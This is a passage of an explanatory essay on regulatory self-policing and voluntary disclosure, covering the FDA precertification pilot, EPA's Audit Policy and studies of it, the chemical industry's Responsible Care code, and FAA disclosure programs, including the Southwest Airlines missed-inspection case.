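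The FDA chose nine of the more than 100 interested companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It proposed to judge developers on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". Since it couldn't observe culture directly, it looked at how companies developed, tested and monitored their software, and at the measures they used to track their own performance. It also wanted them to share data on how products performed after release, which could reveal problems an appraisal had missed.

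Good processes are only indirect evidence of a safe product. A well-organized company may document them easily and still misjudge a particular medical risk. To find out whether the appraisal identified careful developers, the FDA would have needed to compare later problems in products from high-scoring and low-scoring companies. Nine companies that had volunteered and were eager to work with the agency couldn't provide much of a comparison.

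The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. In its final report, it concluded that the approach wouldn't be practical until Congress changed the law, which requires the FDA to judge the device itself, however good its opinion of the company. The agency had tried to use an existing route for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices. But when it clears a new type of device that way, other makers can rely on the same classification, so it couldn't reserve the benefits for developers it had appraised. It also couldn't require all the extra information it wanted, and too few products went through the pilot for a proper test.

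## EPA's Audit Policy and the threat of being caught

In tiered supervision, the agency has to find violations itself. Under its Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, EPA asks firms to find their own violations and reduces penalties for those that report them.

Firms had complained that looking for violations was risky. In the 1990s the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines, although regulators would never have known about the emissions without the audit, as Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues recount in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002). By 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept firms' audits confidential, protected firms that reported their own violations from penalties, or did both. EPA thought many of these laws were too generous. It threatened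 to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them and adopted the Audit Policy as a more cautious alternative.

### What EPA offers

A civil penalty for breaking US environmental law generally has two parts. One reflects the seriousness, or "gravity", of the violation, and the other takes back the money the firm saved by not complying. Under its current Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole gravity penalty if a firm meets nine conditions. One is that it found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system. A firm that found it another way but meets the other eight conditions pays a quarter of the gravity penalty. EPA can still collect the firm's savings in either case. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that acts in good faith and meets the conditions, and it promises not to ask for audit reports routinely.

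The firm has 21 days to report once any employee has good reason to believe a violation may have occurred. It must also report the violation before EPA or anyone else would probably have found it. It usually has 60 days to fix the problem, and it must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with EPA. The policy doesn't cover violations that are found through legally required monitoring, cause serious harm, may pose an imminent danger, break an existing order or agreement, or repeat a recent violation.

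EPA has a good reason for keeping its claim to the money a firm saves by breaking the rules. Suppose a firm knew that EPA checked its smokestack every December. If reporting a violation eliminated the entire penalty, Pfaff and colleagues point out, the firm could turn off its scrubber every January, "discover" the problem in November and keep what it had saved on running costs.

The policy is only guidance, so a firm can't sue EPA for a reduction it thinks it deserves. EPA has made reporting easier. It extended the deadline from 10 days to 21 in 2000, offered special terms in 2008 to new owners who want to clean up their sites, and opened an online portal in December 2015 that processes routine disclosures automatically. By 2018 firms were making about 545 disclosures a year through the portal, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*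 (2018).

### Why a firm would turn itself in

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the basic case for self-reporting in 1994. Suppose a firm has broken a rule and faces a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 fine. If it keeps quiet, it will pay $10,000 on average. If the regulator guarantees a fine of $9,900 for firms that confess, it will confess. A firm that dislikes risk would accept an even higher fine in exchange for certainty.

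The offer barely changes who breaks the rule. A firm that can comply for $8,000 still complies, and one that would have to spend $12,000 still doesn't. But the regulator can now investigate fewer firms. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms find compliance too expensive. Without self-reporting, the regulator must investigate 100 firms to maintain a 10 percent chance of detection. If those 400 report themselves, it needs to investigate only 60 of the remaining 600.

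Those 60 investigations will find no violations, because every firm that didn't confess is complying. The regulator still has to carry them out, because if it did only half as many, a violator's expected fine would fall to $5,000 and no violator would pay $9,900 to confess.

The economist Robert Innes added that self-reporting leads more violators to clean up. In this example, all of them clean up if they report, but only a tenth would have to if they all stayed silent. Innes also showed that firms spend less on hiding their violations when they have the option of reporting them. But if the regulator sets the fine for reporting too low, firms have less reason to prevent violations.

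Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, analyzed a firm that must pay for an audit to learn whether it has broken the rules. For example, a firm that doesn't invest in compliance might have a 50 percent chance of an accidental violation, and EPA might have a 10 percent chance of catching the violation and charging the firm $100,000. Ignoring the rules would then cost the firm $5,000 on average. If an audit costs $1,000, and reporting and fixing a violation costs $4,000, then auditing and dealing with any violation found would cost only $3,000 on average.

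| Cost of complying from the start | Firm's choice without the policy | Firm's choice with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Complies | Complies |
| $4,000 | Complies | Audits and reports |
| $6,000 | Takes its chances | Audits and reports |

The firm in the last row gets better, but the firm in the middle row gets worse because it stops preventing violations and starts cleaning up after them. Stafford concludes that such a policy can't increase initial compliance unless the agency also inspects more or raises fines, since the policy only makes violations cheaper. It can still protect the environment if it leads to enough repairs.

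A threat of new rules works much like a threat of fines. In a 1998 model by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, an industry and a regulator negotiate a voluntary agreement, knowing that the legislature may pass a law if they fail. An industry that sees a 30 percent chance of a law costing it $10 million would spend up to $3 million on voluntary measures to avoid it. At a 60 percent chance, it would spend up to $6 million. An industry that bargains well will spend less. If the industry sees no chance of a law, it will do only what it would have done anyway.

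### Why firms mostly report paperwork violations

EPA has often cited the number of disclosures as proof of the policy's success. In one 1998 newsletter, it described 600 violations, 511 of them by the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Firefighters would need that information, but GTE had not polluted anything.

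Pfaff and colleagues checked whether GTE was typical by comparing disclosures from 1994 to 1999 with violations EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those EPA had found. The average fine per disclosed violation, before any reduction under the policy, was $5,674. It was $17,800 in cases EPA handled internally and $527,236 in those it took to federal court. Disclosed violations also drew lower fines than EPA's internal cases under almost every law. The pattern seems to have lasted, since more than half of the disclosures in 2018 concerned the same emergency-planning law that GTE had broken.

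The way EPA calculates penalties may explain much of this. A firm that reports a violation still has to pay back what it saved by not complying, so reporting is worthwhile only if its chance of getting caught is greater than its savings as a share of the total fine. GTE had saved $52,264, about 2 percent of a potential fine of $2.43 million, so it gained by reporting if it saw more than about a 2 percent chance that EPA would find out. A factory that saved $40,000 by not repairing its pollution controls, and faced a total fine of $100,000, would need to see more than a 40 percent chance.

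Few American firms face a risk that high. In 2001 regulators inspected about 3 percent of the sites that come under hazardous waste rules. A violation is more likely to come to light if it lasts for years or an unhappy employee knows about it. But at inspection rates near this, a firm that cares only about money will mostly report violations that saved it very little. A firm that didn't find its violation systematically has even less reason to report, because it must still pay a quarter of the penalty. It would need to see more than a 25 percent chance of detection, even if the violation had saved it nothing.

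There are also more innocent explanations. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so some of the worst could never appear among the disclosures. It also excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, which rules out many emissions violations, although Pfaff and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. And a firm that admits to polluting may be sued by its neighbors, which is unlikely if it admits only to a missing form.

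Pfaff and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that some firms report minor violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from major ones. They can't tell from their data whether this happens, because nobody knows what the firms left out.

### Do inspectors trust firms that report?

The red herring theory makes sense only if disclosing a violation leads to fewer inspections. EPA doesn't promise this, and its staff disagree about what a disclosure means. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that had turned itself in, but another said he would be more suspicious, since a firm that makes one mistake has probably made others.

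Two studies found that disclosure leads to fewer inspections, but their results differ on which firms benefit. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, examined whether hazardous waste sites that disclosed a violation in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed sites regulated under the Clean Air Act for up to five years after a disclosure.

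| | Stafford | Toffel and Short |
|---|---|---|
| Sites studied | About 631,000 | 19,986 |
| Sites that disclosed | 325 | 688 |
| Effect on inspections, all disclosers | Chance falls by four-fifths on average | Number falls by 17% |
| Effect at sites with clean records | Chance falls from 1.57% to 0.12% at a typical site | Number falls by 23% |
| Effect at sites with poor records | Chance falls from 15.33% to 0.08% at a typical site | No detectable change |

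Stafford estimates that a site with a poor record gains far more from disclosing than one with a clean record, which would make disclosure a very effective way to avoid inspections. Toffel and Short estimate that only sites with clean records gain anything. The two studies cover different laws, and hazardous waste inspectors may respond to disclosure differently from air pollution inspectors. The studies also define a poor record differently. Stafford counts any violation that regulators had detected in the previous five years, while Toffel and Short count violations and enforcement actions in the year of disclosure and the two years before it.

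To separate the effect of disclosing from the effect of being the kind of site that discloses, Stafford used the fact that some states give immunity to firms that report themselves. Immunity makes disclosure more attractive but shouldn't affect how often inspectors visit. If those states also treat disclosers more gently in other ways, her estimate will be too large. Toffel and Short instead matched each discloser with sites in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. Their smaller estimate is probably safer because it compares similar sites over time.

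### Are firms that report more careful?

Toffel and Short also asked whether disclosers deserved the lighter treatment. They argue that disclosure could be a useful signal because a firm has to pay for an audit system and risk drawing attention to itself. A firm with a lot to hide should be less willing to take that risk than one that is mostly in order.

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short 2007), an earlier draft, found that disclosers had better compliance records afterwards, but this may have been because inspectors were more lenient with firms that had come forward. The 2008 version avoids this problem by counting accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. Sites that had to report such releases averaged 1.7 a year beforehand. After a site disclosed a violation, its releases fell by 20 percent, or about one every three years, compared with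 those of similar sites that hadn't disclosed.

Sites with clean records accounted for most of the improvement. Their releases fell by 23 percent, while releases at sites with poor records fell by 7 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The difference between the two groups is only borderline statistically significant, so these results don't establish that disclosure by a firm with a poor record means nothing.

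Selection effects and program effects are also hard to tell apart here. Setting up regular audits may have prevented accidents. But a site might have hired a better manager who both reported old violations and replaced old tanks, in which case accidents would have declined without the policy. The distinction doesn't matter much to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because either way, a site with a clean record that discloses a violation will probably have fewer accidents than others with equally clean records.

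A clean record can also mean that regulators haven't inspected a site. In Stafford's data, 95 percent of hazardous waste sites had no detected violations in five years, but 89 percent had not been inspected in that time. Regulators found violations at about a third of the sites they inspected in 2001. An agency that relies on clean records to interpret disclosures needs to have inspected often enough for those records to be evidence of care.

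Stafford thinks firms could disclose a minor violation and then use the break from inspections to commit a more serious one. Sites with poor records were much more likely to disclose than sites with clean ones, which fits this theory, but they presumably also had more violations to disclose. Toffel and Short's results can't settle the question, because the sites with poor records in their study got no measurable break to exploit. Strategic disclosure probably did little damage at the time. Only about one in 1,000 regulated facilities disclosed a violation in 2001, so far fewer facilities earned a break than were never inspected anyway. The problem would grow if EPA advertised fewer inspections as a reward for disclosure.

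### Do inspections make firms report?

If firms report because they fear getting caught, those inspected more often should report more. Stafford found that sites with at least one inspection in the previous five years were roughly twice as likely to disclose as sites with none, though disclosure was very rare in both groups. A site's longer inspection record mattered more than the latest visit, since an inspection in 2001 made no clear difference to disclosure that year. In a separate study, Toffel and Short also found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or if EPA had targeted them in a campaign encouraging firms to audit and disclose.

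Paul Stretesky of Colorado State University reached the opposite conclusion in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, which compared 551 companies that disclosed violations in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that EPA had caught. The disclosers had faced more inspections, averaging 0.89 per facility over two years compared with 0.37. But they were also larger, and many more had broken the emergency-planning law. After Stretesky adjusted for such differences, an additional inspection was associated with only 4 percent higher odds of disclosure, with a plausible range from 6 percent lower to 16 percent higher. He concluded that spending more on inspections would do little to encourage self-reporting.

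Stretesky's choice of comparison group could explain the disagreement. Stafford compared disclosers with all other regulated sites, most of which no inspector had visited. Stretesky compared them with companies that EPA had caught, and inspections are one of the main ways EPA catches companies.

| | Rarely inspected companies | Often inspected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in violation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
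| Companies that report themselves | 10 | 30 |
| Companies that EPA catches | 10 | 30 |
| Share of known violators that reported themselves | 50% | 50% |

Here, frequent inspection triples the number of companies that report themselves. But a researcher who sees only the known violators will find that half of those in each group reported themselves, and will conclude that inspections make no difference. Stretesky's method tests only whether inspections change how EPA learns of the violations it knows about.

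Some of Stretesky's adjustments may also have hidden an effect of inspections. If companies respond to inspections by checking their paperwork, they will report more emergency-planning violations, and adjusting for the type of violation removes that part of the effect. He also averaged inspections across all of a company's facilities, so even a frightening inspection at one plant would barely change the average for a company with 50. When Stretesky and a colleague, Gabriel, looked only at Clean Air Act violations, they did find more disclosure in industries and regions with more inspections.

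The studies that found a link between inspections and disclosure could have found it because agencies inspect sites they suspect of breaking the rules, and those sites have more violations to disclose. Stafford couldn't rule this out because she couldn't observe violations that nobody reported or detected. An agency could get a much better answer by increasing inspections at randomly chosen sites and counting the disclosures that followed. For now, the evidence suggests on balance that inspections increase disclosure, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

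### What a threat can and can't achieve

Firms probably won't report violations they profit from hiding unless they face a credible threat of being caught. The threat can be small if the violation is a missing form, as GTE's case shows. If the violation saved the firm a lot of money, the chance of detection has to be far higher than most American firms face. As the theory would predict, few of the disclosures involve such violations. Some firms would look for problems and fix them without any threat, because accidents are expensive or because their managers care, but they would have little reason to tell the regulator.

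Getting a firm to report is easier than getting it to change. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when Clean Air Act facilities followed through on commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

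Close surveillance helps, while an explicit threat hurts. Short and Toffel's explanation is that the wrong kind of pressure can undermine a firm's sense that policing itself is the right thing to do. Another possibility is that a direct threat brings in careless firms that would otherwise have stayed out, and that these firms do as little as they can, like the firms that fake compliance in the earlier example. Under either explanation, an agency learns more about a firm that volunteers in a closely inspected industry than about one that volunteers after a warning letter.

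EPA's current approach to enforcement tests this reasoning. D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, describe an agency that prefers compliance assistance and self-disclosure to adversarial enforcement. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* advises companies in Tennessee to disclose violations while this approach lasts. The advice makes sense for a company that expects stricter enforcement to return before its violations are too old to punish, but a company that expects lighter enforcement to continue has less reason to report. EPA can't easily offer such a company more, because it already waives the entire gravity penalty, and letting the company keep what it saved by breaking the rules would reward it for doing so.

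## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Government agencies ran all the programs described so far. Under Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's trade association wrote rules for its own members, and at first nobody outside the industry had to check whether members complied. The association, which renamed itself the American Chemistry Council in 2000, adopted the code in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public that viewed the industry favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

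### What members had to do

Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, emergency planning and the handling of products after sale. Every member of the association had to adopt it, but each company set its own targets and schedule. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

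Members graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association gradually put more pressure on its members. At first, only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 for adopting every practice, and began giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board. Some of these companies reportedly resigned when the association urged them to do more. In 2000 the association decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show them the ranking. Members could also invite a team that included outsiders to verify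 their management systems. The team would check whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked.

### One reputation for the whole industry

Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash attributes this partly to the fact that most chemicals are sold to other manufacturers, so the public hears about accidents but doesn't notice the benefits. Drug companies also make chemicals, but people trust them more because they can feel a medicine working, even though a 1998 study linked drug side effects to more than 100,000 American deaths a year.

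When companies share a reputation, each has too little reason to protect it. Suppose a safety improvement costs a company $3 million and prevents $10 million of damage to the industry's reputation. A company with 10 percent of the industry's business gets only $1 million of the benefit and won't pay for the improvement, but one with 40 percent gets $4 million and will. This helps explain why large chemical companies wanted a common code.

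Poor performers had other reasons to join. Regulators, activists and lawyers were more likely to target them, and after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted industry practice. Since nobody checked members' self-assessments, a careless company could get this protection by doing little more than paying its dues and filing some paperwork. Careless firms therefore gained at least as much from membership as careful ones and had to do no more to get it, so the condition for separating the two was not met.

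The association also had good reason to want poor performers as members, since a program that protects a shared reputation has to reach the companies most likely to damage it. Admitting them makes sense if they then improve, although a program meant to certify careful firms should keep careless ones out.

### Who joined and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested both questions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals factories report releasing each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and ran about a third of the facilities.

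A pound of arsenic is much more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical's emissions by its toxicity. They based the weights on how much of a chemical a company can spill before it must take emergency action. This threshold ranges from one pound for the most toxic chemicals to 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so one pound of the most toxic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size and line of business, and averaged the results for each firm.

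Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. About 9 percent of the firms belonged in 1990. By my calculation from the published estimates, a firm with a 9 percent chance of belonging would have had about a 12 percent chance if it were one standard deviation dirtier than its peers (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much firms differ). The chance would have been about 20 percent if the firm instead operated in sectors that were one standard deviation dirtier. The program therefore attracted firms in dirty sectors more strongly than the dirtiest firms within each sector. Larger and better-known firms were also more likely to join, as expected from the argument about shared reputation.

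Members may have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did. They also measured a facility's size by its number of employees, so an efficient plant with few workers would appear to pollute heavily for its size.

After joining, members improved no faster than other firms, and possibly more slowly. Non-members' yearly emission cuts were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. But when King and Lenox compared each firm's progress relative to its industry in the years it was a member and the years it wasn't, membership made no clear difference. That test is weak because few firms joined or left during the period. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half, so members got cleaner, but there is no sign that the code was the reason.

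King and Lenox also found no evidence that clean firms were leaving to avoid association with dirty ones. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, another study of the chemical industry, suggests that some firms participate to keep a useful institution alive, even though others take advantage of it.

### Correcting for who joined

Simply comparing members with nonmembers can make a program look worse than it is if the firms that join are those that find pollution hardest to cut. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this selection effect by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it may become more likely to join Responsible Care. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member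 too, although nothing about that plant has changed. They also used some firms' membership in the trade association before the code existed.

The early analysis covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, members' plants emitted roughly 20 percent more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants. After the correction, the difference was 3 to 5 percent, which could easily be chance. The plausible range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so any benefit from the program was probably small. Membership seemed to have the worst effect on cleaner plants, perhaps because their managers felt they had already done enough.

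With a larger sample of 3,278 plants and a revised analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. That would cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. I put more weight on the absence of any reduction than on the size of the increase, since the estimated size changed so much between versions. The method also assumes that conditions at a company's other plants don't affect the plant in question, which is doubtful if the plants share managers and engineers.

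The code may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined accidents that employers must report to OSHA, those causing at least one death or three hospitalizations. Using a similar correction for selection, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates favor the program.

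These results can be consistent with the findings on pollution. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company's reputation, but a small rise in routine emissions usually doesn't, so members had more reason to help one another prevent explosions. A program can attract the dirtiest firms and still make them less likely to have a disaster. An agency would miss this benefit if it judged Responsible Care only by its members' emissions, but it would underestimate their pollution if it treated membership as proof of general care.

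### Codes with and without penalties

Other trade associations wrote similar codes, but some required more than others. Nash describes a textile code that was optional for members, about two-thirds of whom did not take part. Those that did tended to supply brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own. These suppliers wanted to stand out from competitors, whereas chemical companies wanted to repair a shared reputation. The forestry association made its code a condition of membership, as the chemical manufacturers did. The chemical distributors' code required members to stop selling to customers whose practices were inconsistent with it, which is a much more specific duty than "ongoing reduction".

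Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs to study adverse selection. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), Lenox draws on that comparison and on research on Responsible Care to argue that programs without explicit penalties are likely to attract bad performers, which then have little reason to improve. Informal pressure, such as embarrassing a chief executive in front of competitors, did not seem to be enough in the chemical industry.

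Trade associations have trouble imposing stronger penalties. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and the association depends on dues from the companies it would be punishing. A company can also avoid a penalty by resigning. Expulsion is therefore a serious threat only if membership is valuable for other reasons, but a valuable membership also attracts firms that don't care about the code.

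In the nuclear power industry, government enforcement backed up self-policing, as with EPA's Audit Policy. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also polices its own members, could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. King and Lenox note that the institute had twice shared its assessment of a member with the commission, which made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain its safety record.

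### Compulsory certification

In 2002 the association announced a redesign. Laws by then required 75 percent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Following the code therefore did little to distinguish a company from one that simply obeyed the law. The association pointed to the redesign when reporters asked about Lenox's findings, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. That was a reasonable answer about the program's future, but it didn't challenge the results for the 1990s. King later cited a federal report that gave the research a direct role in improving the program, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

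Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and facilities by the end of 2007, and companies must renew their certification every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting goals and measuring progress, but they don't require any particular level of emissions.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and corrected for which firms chose to join. On average, certification had no detectable effect. The comparison could understate the benefit if members started improving when the association announced the redesign in 2002, because it would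 count those improvements as pre-certification performance.

Certification has worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems that requires independent verification. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that the standard attracted American manufacturing facilities that already performed better than others, and that they improved further after adopting it. The association modeled its own certification on ISO 14001, so outside audits alone don't explain the difference. It may be because facilities chose ISO 14001 knowing they would be audited, while Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined under easier terms. Those companies also wanted to keep the association's other services, such as lobbying, so even a careless one might rather pay for an audit than leave. The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed, however, and Vidovic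 and colleagues cite another study that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). Since 2017, members' sulfur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 percent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent. The number of facilities reporting these pollutants grew by 14 percent over the same period. These figures don't show what Responsible Care achieved, because there are no figures for similar companies outside the program to compare them with.

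### Voluntary environmental programs as a group

Responsible Care could be an unusually weak program, so it helps to look at others. A 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides combined studies that compared participants in voluntary environmental programs with non-participants. Overall, participants had not improved more than non-participants, and the results were worst for programs in which firms monitored themselves. *Motivating without Mandates*, a later review, is slightly more favorable. It concludes that the effects that studies detect are generally small, and that the most effective programs operate where firms also face community pressure and the threat of regulation.

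A meta-analysis can reduce the influence of chance, but it can't correct a mistake the original studies share. If most of them compared firms that wanted to join with firms that didn't, the combined result will mix selection effects with program effects. An average can also hide differences between programs. If one program cuts pollution by 10 percent and another raises it by 10 percent, the average effect is zero, but a regulator would want to copy the first and close the second.

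Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the usual statistical corrections for selection may go too far and control for some of the ways in which programs work, just as Stretesky's adjustments may have hidden part of the effect of inspections.

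## Voluntary disclosure in aviation

Members of Responsible Care graded themselves on how well they followed good practices. In the main voluntary programs in US aviation, people and companies instead report what went wrong. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, promises them some protection from punishment.

The FAA can't learn much by counting fatal accidents, because large airlines have so few. In 2018, an engine failure killed a Southwest Airlines passenger, the first US passenger death in nine years (Creedy, 2020, *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*). Mistakes that could have led to an accident are far more common, but often only the people who made them know about them. A mechanic who realizes he skipped a step last week can usually keep quiet about it.

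### Who reports, and to whom

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from individuals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, a person who reported it to NASA within 10 days can still avoid a fine or a suspended license. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the person's first in five years. The FAA wrote in an old circular that the system's effectiveness depends on the "free, unrestricted flow of information".

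An airline sets up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for its own employees by agreement with the FAA and usually a labor union, and a committee with a member from each reviews the reports employees submit. If the committee accepts a report, it may ask for a remedy such as extra training, but the FAA doesn't penalize the employee and the airline agrees not to use the report for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Unlike NASA's system, ASAP lets the airline see what its own employees are getting wrong. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information* (2023) expanded the ASAP information that the agency withholds from the public.

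The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets airlines, repair stations and flight schools report their own violations to the FAA inspectors who oversee them.

| | NASA's system | ASAP | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Employees of a participating airline | Companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA | A committee from the FAA, the airline and usually a union | The company's FAA inspector |
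| Main promise | No fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation | No FAA penalty and no discipline for an accepted report | No FAA action on an accepted report |

If an employee's ASAP report reveals that the airline broke a rule, the airline can still disclose the violation and avoid a penalty, even though the FAA already knows about it. Without this exception, an employee's report might leave the airline open to a penalty, and managers would have a reason to discourage reporting.

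### What a company has to do

The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) sets five conditions for accepting a company's report:

1. **The company reports promptly.** It must notify the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation and before the agency learns of it by other means. The FAA ordinarily rejects a report that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident.
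2. **The violation was inadvertent.** The company must not have broken the rule deliberately or recklessly.
3. **The company is still fit to operate.** The violation must not raise a reasonable question about its qualifications.
4. **The company stops at once.** It must end the conduct that caused the violation, to the FAA's satisfaction.
5. **The company makes a lasting fix.** It must agree on corrective steps and a schedule with the FAA, and then audit itself to check that the steps worked.

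If the FAA accepts the report, it takes no action against the company and closes the case once it is satisfied with the fix. When similar violations from before the report are discovered later, the FAA reopens the case only if the company failed to carry out the fix. It also does not release the records to the public. An individual employee gets the same leniency only in narrower circumstances. For example, the company's faulty procedures must have caused the mistake, and the employee must have told the company immediately.

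If the FAA rejects a report, it investigates and can use the entire report as evidence. A company that reports a deliberate violation as an accident therefore risks giving the FAA much of the case against it. But the same risk may make an honest company hesitate to report a mistake that an inspector might consider reckless.

The FAA's offer is more generous than EPA's Audit Policy because it lets a company keep what it saved by breaking the rules. Apart from the cost of the fix, an airline would gain by reporting a violation even if detection were very unlikely, so the FAA should hear about more of the violations that save companies money. However, an airline could repeatedly break a rule to save money and then confess. To prevent this, the FAA has to enforce its conditions that the violation was unintentional, that the airline stopped it at once, and that the fix will last.

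### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000. Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007, that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told the FAA the next day.

What followed became public in 2008, after two FAA inspectors complained to Congress. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) found that the FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest's maintenance should have made sure the airline grounded the 46 aircraft, but instead encouraged it to file a formal disclosure, which would protect it from a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19. Southwest said at the time that it was complying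 with the order, but it kept flying aircraft it had not inspected.

In the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of them landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When it inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five. The auditors estimated that aircraft had flown in violation of the order for up to nine months in all, carrying 6 million passengers.

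Southwest told the FAA about the violation within about a day, which met the first condition for disclosure, but it didn't stop the violation at once. There was also good reason to doubt that it would fix the problem permanently. The FAA had already accepted several of its disclosures about similar safety orders without making sure that Southwest had solved the underlying problem. Southwest violated four such orders eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008.

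The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's local office and Southwest. The manager who handled the airline's disclosures had worked under the same supervisor at the FAA, and had joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving the agency. The supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without review by an FAA manager. Since 2003, the FAA had also officially defined its customers as the people and companies that used its services, which in practice meant airlines and other businesses more than passengers.

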